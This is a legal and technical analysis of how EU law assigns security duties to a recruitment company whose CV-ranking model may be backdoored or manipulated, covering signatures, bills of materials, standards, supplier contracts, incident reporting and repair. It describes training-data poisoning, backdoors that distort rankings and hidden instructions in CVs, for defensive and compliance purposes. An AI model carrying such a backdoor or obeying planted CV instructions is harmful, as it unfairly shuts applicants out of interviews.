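A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor, because the signature shows only that the file was signed with the publisher's key and has not changed since. The signature would be valid even if the publisher had unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents, if the publisher had planted the backdoor, or if a thief had signed the file with a stolen key.

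Signatures are still useful because they link other evidence to a specific file. If the company scanned a model in March, a matching hash shows that the model running in October is the one it scanned. If the publisher later discovers poisoning in a release, the company can check whether it has that release.

The buyer also has to get the right public key, because a key from a fake repository would only show that the repository's publisher had signed the software. LiteLLM's maintainers, who began signing their Docker images after the attack, recommend fetching the key from a fixed point in the project's history, which nobody can alter unnoticed.

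A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was produced, such as the source code and automated process used. PyPI offers attestations through Trusted Publishers, a system that also replaces long-lived upload keys with short-lived ones. If a project normally publishes attestations, a release without one is suspicious. This check could have exposed the direct uploads of LiteLLM, which has since adopted Trusted Publishers. An attacker who changes the source code or the build process can still obtain a genuine attestation for a malicious package.

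An attestation for a model could link its weights to a training program and to the hash of a dataset. A buyer can rarely confirm this link by repeating the training, because training is expensive and may not produce exactly the same weights. The attestation also doesn't show whether the dataset contained poisoned data.

### Scanning and isolated loading

Malware scanners look for harmful code in packages and model files. A clean result means that the scanner recognised nothing harmful, but gives no evidence about what the model has learned. Scanners also introduce risk, as Trivy's role in the LiteLLM attack shows. A scanner that only needs to read files should not have access to the keys for publishing a release.

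Isolated loading means opening a new model on a separate machine or in a restricted environment that has no passwords, applicants' data or internet access. The company can inspect the model there, convert it to a format that holds only weights and copy the result to its normal systems. This limits what hidden code can steal if the other checks have missed it, but doesn't prove that the model is safe. It also doesn't protect against a backdoor, which does its harm through the model's scores, because those scores have to leave the isolated environment for the product to work.

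Ordinary security offers effective methods for checking software packages that a small company can afford. When applied to models, these methods establish only which file the company has. The company still needs AI-specific tests, despite their limits, to assess whether that file is safe.

### A bill of materials for the recruitment tool

When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, companies had to find out whether they had installed either of the two compromised versions. LiteLLM's maintainers published scripts for searching old build records. A company with an up-to-date bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, could have searched that instead if it included indirect dependencies. The CRA requires only top-level dependencies to be listed, and a list limited to those would miss a copy of LiteLLM that another package had brought in.

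Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and datasets. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) recommends CycloneDX for automated builds and SPDX 3.0 for organisations that want an ISO-standardised format. CycloneDX has fields for model architecture, training settings and performance, while the AI and dataset profiles of SPDX include training methods, limitations and energy use.

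A bill of materials in a valid format can still contain useless information. Garberding used an automatic tool to generate one for Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. The tool listed "for" and "an" as training datasets and "of Liability" as the model's technical limitation. Someone at the recruitment company would have to read the bill of materials before relying on it.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which consists of national cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission to publish minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, grouped into seven clusters. These elements add to the minimum elements for all software, which CISA and other agencies, including those of Germany and France, updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The table applies the seven clusters to the ranker.

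| G7 cluster | Illustrative entries for the CV ranker |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, version and date of the bill; the tool that generated it; how the components depend on each other; the author's signature |
| System | Ranker version 3.2; upload form, PDF reader, hidden-text check, model and results screen; the path of a CV through them |
| Models | Base model's name, publisher, exact version, licence and hash; the same details for the adapter, with a note of the base model it belongs to |
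| Datasets | 50,000 past applications, with sources, labelling method, hash and a note that they contain personal data; the base model's training data, marked as unknown where the publisher has not disclosed it |
| Infrastructure | Every package, including indirect dependencies; the software that runs the model; a link to a list of hardware |
| Security | Access controls, hidden-text check and isolated loading; any certificates; a link to known vulnerabilities |
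| Performance indicators | 15 successful attacks in 500 attempts, with the test conditions; average time to resolve an incident |

The entry "unknown" is one of the most useful in the table because it shows an assessor which claims the company can't support. The G7 group asks for this exact word in some fields, including a model's hash when whoever writes the bill of materials has no access to the file.

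The bill can still omit tools that can change or publish a product. Trivy was never part of LiteLLM, so an ordinary list of LiteLLM's components would not have included it. The recruitment company should therefore keep a second list of such tools for its own product. It may also want to give customers a shorter version of the bill, since an attacker could use the full one to find out which base model to practise on.

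The G7 elements are voluntary, and the group says a bill of materials is not enough unless the user connects it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the elements could help with some duties under the AI Act. The clearest match is Annex IV, which requires documentation of third-party components and the provenance of training data. An accurate bill of materials would supply much of this documentation, but no rule makes it sufficient to meet the requirement.

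### ETSI EN 304 223

The recruitment company can already use one finished European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. ETSI is a European standards organisation separate from CEN and CENELEC. The full text, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), is free to download. The standard builds on British and American guidelines and a British government code of practice, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains.

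The standard combines AI-specific and conventional measures, so it covers much of what prEN 18282 leaves out. It assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt models, and to system operators, who run them. The recruitment company is a developer because it fine-tunes a model, and also an operator if it hosts the ranker. Its main duties for outside components would be:

- follow secure supply chain processes for software, and assess the AI-specific risks of every external component;
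- justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model, for example because no other supplier exists, add controls to reduce the risk, and share this documentation with users;
- repeat the evaluations of a released model before using it, and not simply accept the publisher's results;
- tell users before updating a model.

Developers must also publish hashes for the model components they release, and document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The standard recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time, so that developers can check whether their data contains poisoned material reported later. It also recommends that developers help operators deal with model changes, for example by offering fixed versions of models that customers use over the internet. This would help with silent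 updates, but it is only a recommendation, and a supplier that does not follow the standard has no reason to observe it.

These provisions are sensible, but the standard doesn't specify which supply chain processes are secure enough. It mentions bills of materials only through a background reference, and it requires hashes but not signatures. Two companies could both claim to follow it even if only one used lock files and isolated loading.

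One provision also fits poorly with EU law because it lets operators choose controls partly based on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Article 9 of the AI Act concerns harm to applicants, and the Commission, in its CRA guidance, rejects a company's own risk tolerance as a basis for accepting risk.

Following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. "EN" means only that a recognised European body has adopted the standard. A standard gives that presumption only if the Official Journal references it, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for the Act. EN 304 223 lists the Act among its background references but has no annex linking its provisions to Article 15. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security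 Requirements for AI Models* (2025).

The company can still cite the standard in its technical documentation as evidence of accepted good practice. This is especially useful for packages and hosting, where prEN 18282 would not give it a presumption of conformity either. The company should attach the lock files, hashes, scan results and bill of materials for each release, because an authority can check those without deciding what "secure software supply chain processes" means.

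## Who answers for a component the provider did not make

When a recruitment company builds an applicant-ranking system on another company's base model, only the model's publisher is likely to know what went into its training and who had access to the data. But if a backdoor in the model lowers an applicant's ranking, the market surveillance authority will turn to the recruitment company, whose name is on the system, because Article 15 applies to the system as a whole.

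What suppliers must tell the company partly determines how well it can answer for their components. Article 25 of the AI Act covers the supply chain of high-risk systems, and Articles 53 and 55 cover the makers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has its own rules on components.

### How somebody else becomes the provider

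Under Article 25(1), in the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, as a reseller of the ranker might. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer might do this by retraining the ranker on its own past hires in a way the company had not planned for.
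- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs.

A separate rule covers products such as medical devices. If a manufacturer sells a device under its own name with an AI safety component bought from another company, the manufacturer is the provider of that component.

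In the first three cases, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus on AI specified that this help includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That wording fits only the third case, because in the other two the system was already high-risk.

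Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Commission's draft classification guidelines treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises its office assistant for CV screening but forbids that use in the small print could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

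### The written agreement with suppliers

The recruitment company is usually in a different position, because it builds its own system from parts made by others. Article 25(4) requires the company and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the ranker to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully with the Act.

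The Act doesn't specify how much help a supplier must give. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a request must be necessary for a specific obligation, and that a provider may ask for more when a component has a greater influence on the system's risks. The company could ask the maker of its base model how it screened the training data, but it could ask much less of the supplier of the fonts on the results screen. For Article 15, Schnurr suggests that suppliers share their test procedures, possible vulnerabilities, safeguards and patches. Since attackers could use some of this information, he proposes giving the most sensitive parts to an authority or a trusted third party, though he notes that Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for either.

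Responsibility is harder to assign in long supply chains. One company may make a model, a second may build it into an assistant, and a third may build the assistant into a hiring tool without knowing all the suppliers further up. Schnurr recommends that each company get information from its direct suppliers. He would also apply the duty only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

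The first recommendation is sensible, since nobody can sign an agreement with a company they can't identify. The second is harder to reconcile with the text. Article 25(4) exempts tools, services, processes and components that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, but it expressly keeps general-purpose models within the duty. People who download a free model rarely have a contract with its publisher about a particular hiring tool, so if only such contracts counted, including these models would have almost no effect. The research series behind the paper had support or input from companies that would often be the suppliers, including Apple and Microsoft, although the views are Schnurr's own.

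It is unclear what happens if a supplier refuses to sign. The Act's penalties target "operators", and Article 3's list of operators does not include firms that supply only a dataset or a tool. The provider's only remedy may be to buy elsewhere.

A small company would benefit most from a standard contract that it could present to a large vendor. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model contract terms free of charge. These were still only a possibility in June 2026, and there was no sign of them in early December.

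### What the makers of general-purpose models owe

Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system, whether or not they have a contract. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, help them comply with the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. Makers of models that came out before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

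Most Annex XII items describe the model and how to connect it to other software. The table shows how much this information would help the recruitment company assess whether someone has tampered with its base model.

| Information | Can the company demand it? | Use in assessing tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the maker curated it | Yes, under Annex XII | Some: it shows which sources outsiders could have written to, but not whether anyone did |
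| Release date, distribution methods and related software versions | Yes, under Annex XII | Some: it helps the company recognise an official release |
| Architecture, size and input formats | Yes, under Annex XII | Almost none, because a tampered copy has the same ones |
| Hashes of the model files | Not under Annex XII, but arguably under Article 25(4) | Reveals changes made after release, not before |
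| Results of searches for backdoors | Not under Annex XII, but arguably under Article 25(4) | The most direct evidence, though a clean result proves little |

The Commission can ask for more. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and that later that month the Commission wrote to several model makers to ask about model security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The answers go to the Commission, so they help the recruitment company only if a maker also shares them with its customers.

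Among AI models, only those with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, are subject to a cybersecurity requirement of their own. Under Article 55, their makers must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whereas Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level for high-risk systems. Nolte and colleagues compare the two articles. A court would be unlikely to treat "adequate" as a lower standard, even though an English reader might take it to mean barely sufficient, because the German version uses *angemessen* in both articles and all official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic.

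The two duties still protect against different things. The preamble links cybersecurity under Article 55 to dangers such as theft of the model, unauthorised release and the circumvention of safety measures. A vendor could guard well against all of these and still supply a model that obeys instructions hidden in CVs. Compliance with Article 55 is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not easily alter the model on the vendor's servers, but it does little to show that the model is suitable for ranking people.

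### Due diligence under the Cyber Resilience Act

If employers install the ranker, the CRA also requires the company to exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise the product's security. This includes free components whose authors have no duties under the CRA. According to Orrick, a manufacturer is responsible for a product that contains open-source components, but not for each component's own compliance.

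Recital 34 of the CRA suggests that manufacturers check a component by looking for a CE marking, seeing whether it receives regular security updates, searching public vulnerability databases or running extra tests. The first three checks work reasonably well for a PDF reader, but a poisoned model could pass them all, because an undiscovered backdoor would not appear in those databases. Only the extra tests examine the model itself. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* notes that a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must inform whoever makes or maintains it and pass on details of any fix.

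The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) treats open-source projects more lightly. Free software that its makers do not monetise generally does not count as being on the market. An open-source steward is a foundation or company that gives such software sustained support and plays a main role in keeping it viable for commercial use. Stewards may not affix the CE marking. From December 2027 they must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*. Manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, but stewards are exempt from fines.

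It is doubtful whether any of this covers someone who publishes only a model's weights. The CRA defines software as computer code, which the European Commission interpreted in its March draft guidance as machine code or source code. A weights file contains several billion numbers and is neither in the ordinary sense. The program that loads the weights is software, and so is the finished ranker.

### Three ways to get a base model

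Suppose the company first rents its base model from a large vendor's online service. The vendor owes the company the Annex XII documentation and a written agreement under Article 25(4), and if the model has systemic risk, the vendor also has the Article 55 duty. Vendors that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have also promised to answer necessary requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The CRA probably does not cover the vendor's service, but NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security, applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

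When a model runs only on the vendor's servers, the company using it has the most rights on paper and the least to examine. It can demand notice of updates and ask for access for testing, but it can't scan the weights, and the vendor can invoke trade secrets. If the company rents the model through a cloud marketplace, its contract is with the marketplace. On Schnurr's reading, the model's maker would then owe the company nothing under Article 25(4), although the documentation duty in Article 53 would remain.

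If the company downloads an open-weight model that another company has released, the documentation the publisher must provide depends on the licence. If the licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model, and the publisher makes the weights, architecture and usage information public, Article 53(2) waives the Annex XII documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The publisher must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the licence forbids commercial use or use by large companies, the Commission does not regard it as free and open-source, so the publisher must provide the full documentation.

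The written agreement remains a problem. The publisher appears to owe the company one, because the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, but the publisher may have a million other downloaders and a licence that disclaims all warranties. The company can write to request an agreement and should keep a copy of the request. It can at least check the model's files, which it could not do with the rented model. The exemption does cover the free packages that load the model, so their maintainers owe the company nothing under Article 25(4).

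In the third variant, the company finds a model on a hub that an anonymous user has already fine-tuned for reading CVs. The original publisher's documentation, if there is any, describes the model before the change. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses roughly a third or more of the original training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the anonymous user probably has no duties under Article 53, and neither does the recruitment company when it fine-tunes a model itself. Article 25(4) may apply to the user in theory, but the company cannot sign an agreement with someone it cannot identify. An individual who offers software for free is outside the CRA, as Orrick notes, and hosting a file does not by itself make the hub responsible for it.

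In practice, nobody upstream is bound, so the company alone would answer for the fine-tuned model. No rule forbids using it, but the company would have to explain in its technical documentation why it chose a model of unknown origin instead of fine-tuning the original on its own job applications. I can't think of a good reason for that choice in a tool that decides who gets an interview.

 

### One accountable party

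Making the final provider solely responsible has clear advantages. A rejected applicant or an authority knows whom to approach without having to trace a backdoor through the supply chain. The provider also chooses the parts, knows what the system is for and can add protection around a weak model, such as scoring only visible text. The model's maker can do none of this because it doesn't know that somebody is using its model to rank job applicants. If the provider could blame its suppliers, it would have less reason to choose them carefully.

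The objection to making the provider answer for such a component is that a firm of twenty people has to vouch for a model that cost millions to train and that the firm may never see. Such a firm cannot negotiate with a large vendor as an equal. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some risks are cheaper and more reliable to fix once, in the model, than separately in every product built on it. They also note that software makers in the United States have sometimes passed risks on to users who had no practical control over them.

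However, heavier duties on suppliers could leave small providers with fewer well-documented models to choose from. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find their obligations uncertain or excessive may stop serving high-risk uses, and an open-weight publisher can do that by adding one line to its licence.

On balance, holding a single provider accountable seems right for the people the system affects, but that provider can demand too little information. Supplying hashes, prompt notice of any suspected tampering and a summary of backdoor tests would take a model's maker little effort and reveal few secrets. The AI Office could add all three to its model contract terms without a change in the law. Until then, "appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 15(5) should be read as allowing for what a provider could not find out, if it asked, recorded the answer and limited the damage the component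 could do.

The Commission's planned guidelines on the AI value chain could settle several of these points, especially whether the publisher of a free model owes anything to a downloader it has never dealt with and how far a supplier must pass requests up the chain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was working on the guidelines. No draft had appeared by early December.

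## Monitoring, reporting and repair after release

The recruitment company's conformity assessment covers the ranker as it was at the time, tested against the attacks its testers knew. Article 15(1) requires the ranker to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but attackers keep improving after the assessment. If the company changes the ranker to repair damage from an attack, it may need a new conformity assessment.

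### What the provider and the employer must do

Under Article 12, the ranker must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data and to check whether the ranker still complies. Where relevant, this monitoring includes analysing how the ranker interacts with other AI systems. The provider must set this out in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

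The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke replaces that requirement with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 15 starts to apply to the ranker.

Article 26 also requires employers to monitor the ranker according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that the ranker presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. In its instructions, the company could ask recruiters to report any shortlisted candidate who lacks a required qualification, because being told only to "watch for anomalies" would give them little to act on.

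### Signals of manipulation

Ordinary security monitoring can detect some signs of an attack, such as a package whose hash has changed or a server contacting an unknown address. Others appear only in the rankings. Recruiters may start overruling the scores more often, one odd phrase may turn up in many high-ranked CVs, or the scores of a fixed set of test CVs may jump overnight.

A change in who gets shortlisted is harder to interpret. Suppose 40 per cent of an employer's applicants are women, and they normally get about 40 of its 100 shortlist places each week. One week they get 28. If every applicant is equally likely to be shortlisted, a result this low happens in roughly one week in 100, so a company with 50 such customers would see one about every two weeks without any attack. It should score the same CVs again on a clean copy of the ranker each time. If ten employers see the same drop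 at once, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the company can notice this only if employers share their figures.

### Logs and applicants' data

The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the company hosts the ranker, it will hold most of the logs. If employers install it, they will hold most of the logs, and the company needs an agreed way to get them.

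The most useful log would contain each CV, its score, the version of the ranker and any text that the hidden-text check removed. It would also hold a large amount of personal data, mostly about unsuccessful applicants. Data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Articles 19 and 26 let that law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs, but they don't specify when it would.

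Deleting everything after six months is also risky, because a backdoor can stay hidden for longer. The company could keep full CVs for a short period, and keep scores, version numbers and hashes for longer under a code instead of a name. The coded records would still be personal data if someone could link the code to an applicant. The company could use them to see which version ranked her, but it would need her CV to score her again. When it suspects an attack, it should therefore suspend routine deletion of the affected records and document why.

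### A compromised package alters the rankings for a week

Suppose the company is based in Germany and employers in Germany, France and Spain have installed its ranker. On Monday 6 March 2028, the company ships an update containing a compromised package for reading PDFs. The added code deletes work experience from the CVs of applicants whose names suggest they belong to an ethnic minority. At 9 a.m. on 13 March, an engineer confirms what has happened.

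Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. Only the last of these is likely for a CV ranker.

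One example of a reportable breach in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The guidance also counts indirect harm, such as when an employer considers only the candidates who passed the AI's first check. None of its examples involves an attacker, but it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which fits this case. The week of altered rankings is therefore probably a serious incident.

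The draft would limit reports to significant interference with fundamental rights "on a large scale", a condition the Act does not contain. The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action. But it sets no numerical threshold, and the condition works against the draft's aim of early warning, since an attack on one small employer may be the first sign of a wider campaign.

Now suppose the package had instead raised the score of anyone whose CV contained a secret phrase. Good candidates would still lose interviews, but not because of their ethnicity or gender. The company could argue that this breaches no obligation protecting fundamental rights, but an applicant could reply that data protection is a fundamental right and that the ranker processed her data wrongly. The draft does not settle this. Even if the incident is not "serious", Article 20 requires the company to correct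 a non-compliant system immediately and to inform the authority if the system presents a risk.

### Deadlines under the two laws

Article 73 sets a general deadline of 15 days for reporting an incident, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. The deadline for deaths is 10 days. If an employer using the system notices the problem on Thursday and tells the provider on Monday, four of the 15 days may already have passed. Under the draft, employers should inform the provider within 24 hours.

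The deadline is two days for a "widespread infringement", which can include an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in at least two other member states, as it might here. But the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether discrimination in hiring qualifies. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the company can send one within two days in case the shorter deadline applies.

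Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies because employers installed the ranker. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security, including any incident that introduces malicious code into the product. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month of that notification for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available for an actively exploited vulnerability.

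According to Orrick, the Commission's July 2026 guidance interprets "becoming aware" in line with data protection guidelines, under which the reporting period starts once an organisation is reasonably certain that an incident has occurred. A first suspicion does not start the period, but the organisation must investigate it promptly.

| Latest date | Law | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 9 a.m. | CRA | Early warning |
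| 15 March | AI Act | Report, if this is a widespread infringement |
| 16 March, 9 a.m. | CRA | Fuller notification |
| 28 March | AI Act | Report, if this is any other serious incident of this kind |
| One month after the fuller notification | CRA | Final report |

The CRA duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market, so a ranker sold in 2026 can be subject to it while remaining outside Article 15 for years. The start date for Article 73 is less clear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but that duty can have little practical effect on the ranker before the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027.

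### Attacks reportable under only one law

The same company may have to report very different attacks under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, because the first concerns harm to people and the second the security of the product.

| Attack on an installed ranker | Article 73 of the AI Act | Article 14 of the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Package lowers the scores of an ethnic minority | Yes, if on a large scale | Yes |
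| Package raises the score of anyone using a secret phrase | Doubtful | Yes |
| Package only steals employers' passwords | No | Yes |
| One applicant's hidden instruction wins her an interview | Probably not | Unclear |

If recruiters use the ranker only through a browser, the CRA probably does not apply. The first attack would then be reportable only under the AI Act, and the password theft would not be reportable under either Article, though other laws might require a report.

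The last row is unclear because the CRA covers vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission, and it is uncertain whether a language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability. If it does, any company whose detector regularly catches CVs containing such instructions may already have a vulnerability to report.

### Where the reports go

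Under the CRA, manufacturers notify a national computer security incident response team and ENISA through a single platform. The AI Act requires the company to report to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred, in this case three. A company that builds a ranker on its own general-purpose model would generally report to the AI Office instead.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation. That proposal is separate from the Omnibus on AI, and the amended Article 73 does not refer to the entry point, so the company should plan to report separately under each law.

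Article 73(9) spares some providers from reporting the same incident twice if another EU law already requires equivalent reports. But they must still report breaches of fundamental rights, which are the only kind of serious incident the ranker is likely to cause, so the exemption would not help the company.

The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission didn't publish a draft until 26 September 2025. It took comments until 7 November, and providers still appear to have no final version. The draft defers explaining how it relates to CRA reporting and has unfinished passages marked with dots. The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate entries for when the provider detected the incident and when it realised that it had to report it, so the company should log both times.

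### Repairing the ranker without destroying evidence

Article 73(6) forbids the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it has informed the authorities first. The draft guidance extends this to software updates of the affected components and changes to log files. The company can tell employers to stop using the ranker immediately, because switching it off does not alter it, but it would need to inform the authorities before replacing the package.

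This need not delay the repair much, because the company must inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. It can copy the affected installation and its logs, send a short notice, and then replace the package with a clean version. Afterwards it should rescore the week's CVs and tell employers which applicants wrongly missed the shortlist.

The repair depends on the attack. A new input filter can block a hidden phrase within hours, but a poisoned model needs retraining, which takes longer.

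The CRA allows temporary measures. Sorena's *Security updates vs functionality updates*, a vendor's summary of the Commission's answers to common questions, lists workarounds and configuration advice as possible remedies alongside patches. The CRA also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. Separate updates help under the AI Act too, because a small repair is easier to assess alone than when it is bundled with a redesigned scoring method.

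### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

An unplanned change is a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, only if it also affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A repair after an unforeseen attack is therefore not always a substantial modification. For example, restoring a clean version of the PDF package should not need a new assessment, because it returns the ranker to the state that the company assessed.

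Retraining after an attack is harder to classify. The ranker's purpose stays the same, but its accuracy may fall for some groups of applicants, which could affect compliance. Read literally, "affected" could also include a repair that makes the ranker more secure. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, supports a narrower reading, because its test is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. CERRE reports that the guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

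CERRE uses a recruitment tool to show how unclear it is which changes count as substantial. In one case, the employer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly changes accuracy. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the initial assessment anticipated. Changes to filters can also matter because they alter the system's safeguards.

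A repair can cause problems elsewhere even if it is not substantial. CERRE describes a hospital where an update improves one system's risk scores but makes a second system, tuned to the old scores, less reliable. An employer could have the same problem if another tool automatically invites everyone the ranker scores above 60. The company should warn such employers before it releases a retrained model in which a score of 60 means something different.

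### Planning changes in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. This suits a ranker that updates itself every night. A company that retrains by hand can instead rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned.

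A useful plan would list changes and set limits on them. For example, it could allow the company to remove poisoned records and retrain the same base model, provided that agreement with expert recruiters stays above 88 per cent, the attack success rate stays below the declared level, and no group's shortlisting rate falls by more than a stated margin. The company could quickly release a retrained model that met these conditions. If the model failed to meet them, or the company needed a different base model that the plan did not cover, the change could require a new assessment.

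A plan that permitted "any change needed for security" would defeat the purpose of the rule, especially because the company assesses itself. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each reduce accuracy by half a percentage point would reduce it by five points. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would add work.

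Reading the rule too strictly can also discourage proper repairs. A company that fears a new assessment may put a weak filter in front of a poisoned model instead of retraining it as it should. The assessment could cause a longer delay for a biometric system that needs an outside assessor. The Blue Guide reduces this problem by not requiring providers to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

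The CRA is clearer about security fixes. Under its recital 39, a security update designed to reduce risk is not a substantial modification if the intended purpose stays the same. Orrick reports that the test in the July guidance is whether an update changes the purpose, significantly alters the cybersecurity risk profile or affects compliance with the essential requirements. For a product placed on the market before the CRA's main obligations apply, a substantial modification does not oblige the manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a significant design change brings an old system under the Act as a whole.

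Retraining a model to remove a backdoor could therefore be an ordinary security update under the CRA but a substantial modification under the AI Act, which also covers accuracy and data quality. CERRE recommends using the CRA guidance's method but not its thresholds, and publishing lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, like those in EU guidance on medical software. The Commission's AI Act guidelines on substantial modification are not yet final and could include such lists. Urgent security repairs that stay within tested limits should be listed as not substantial.
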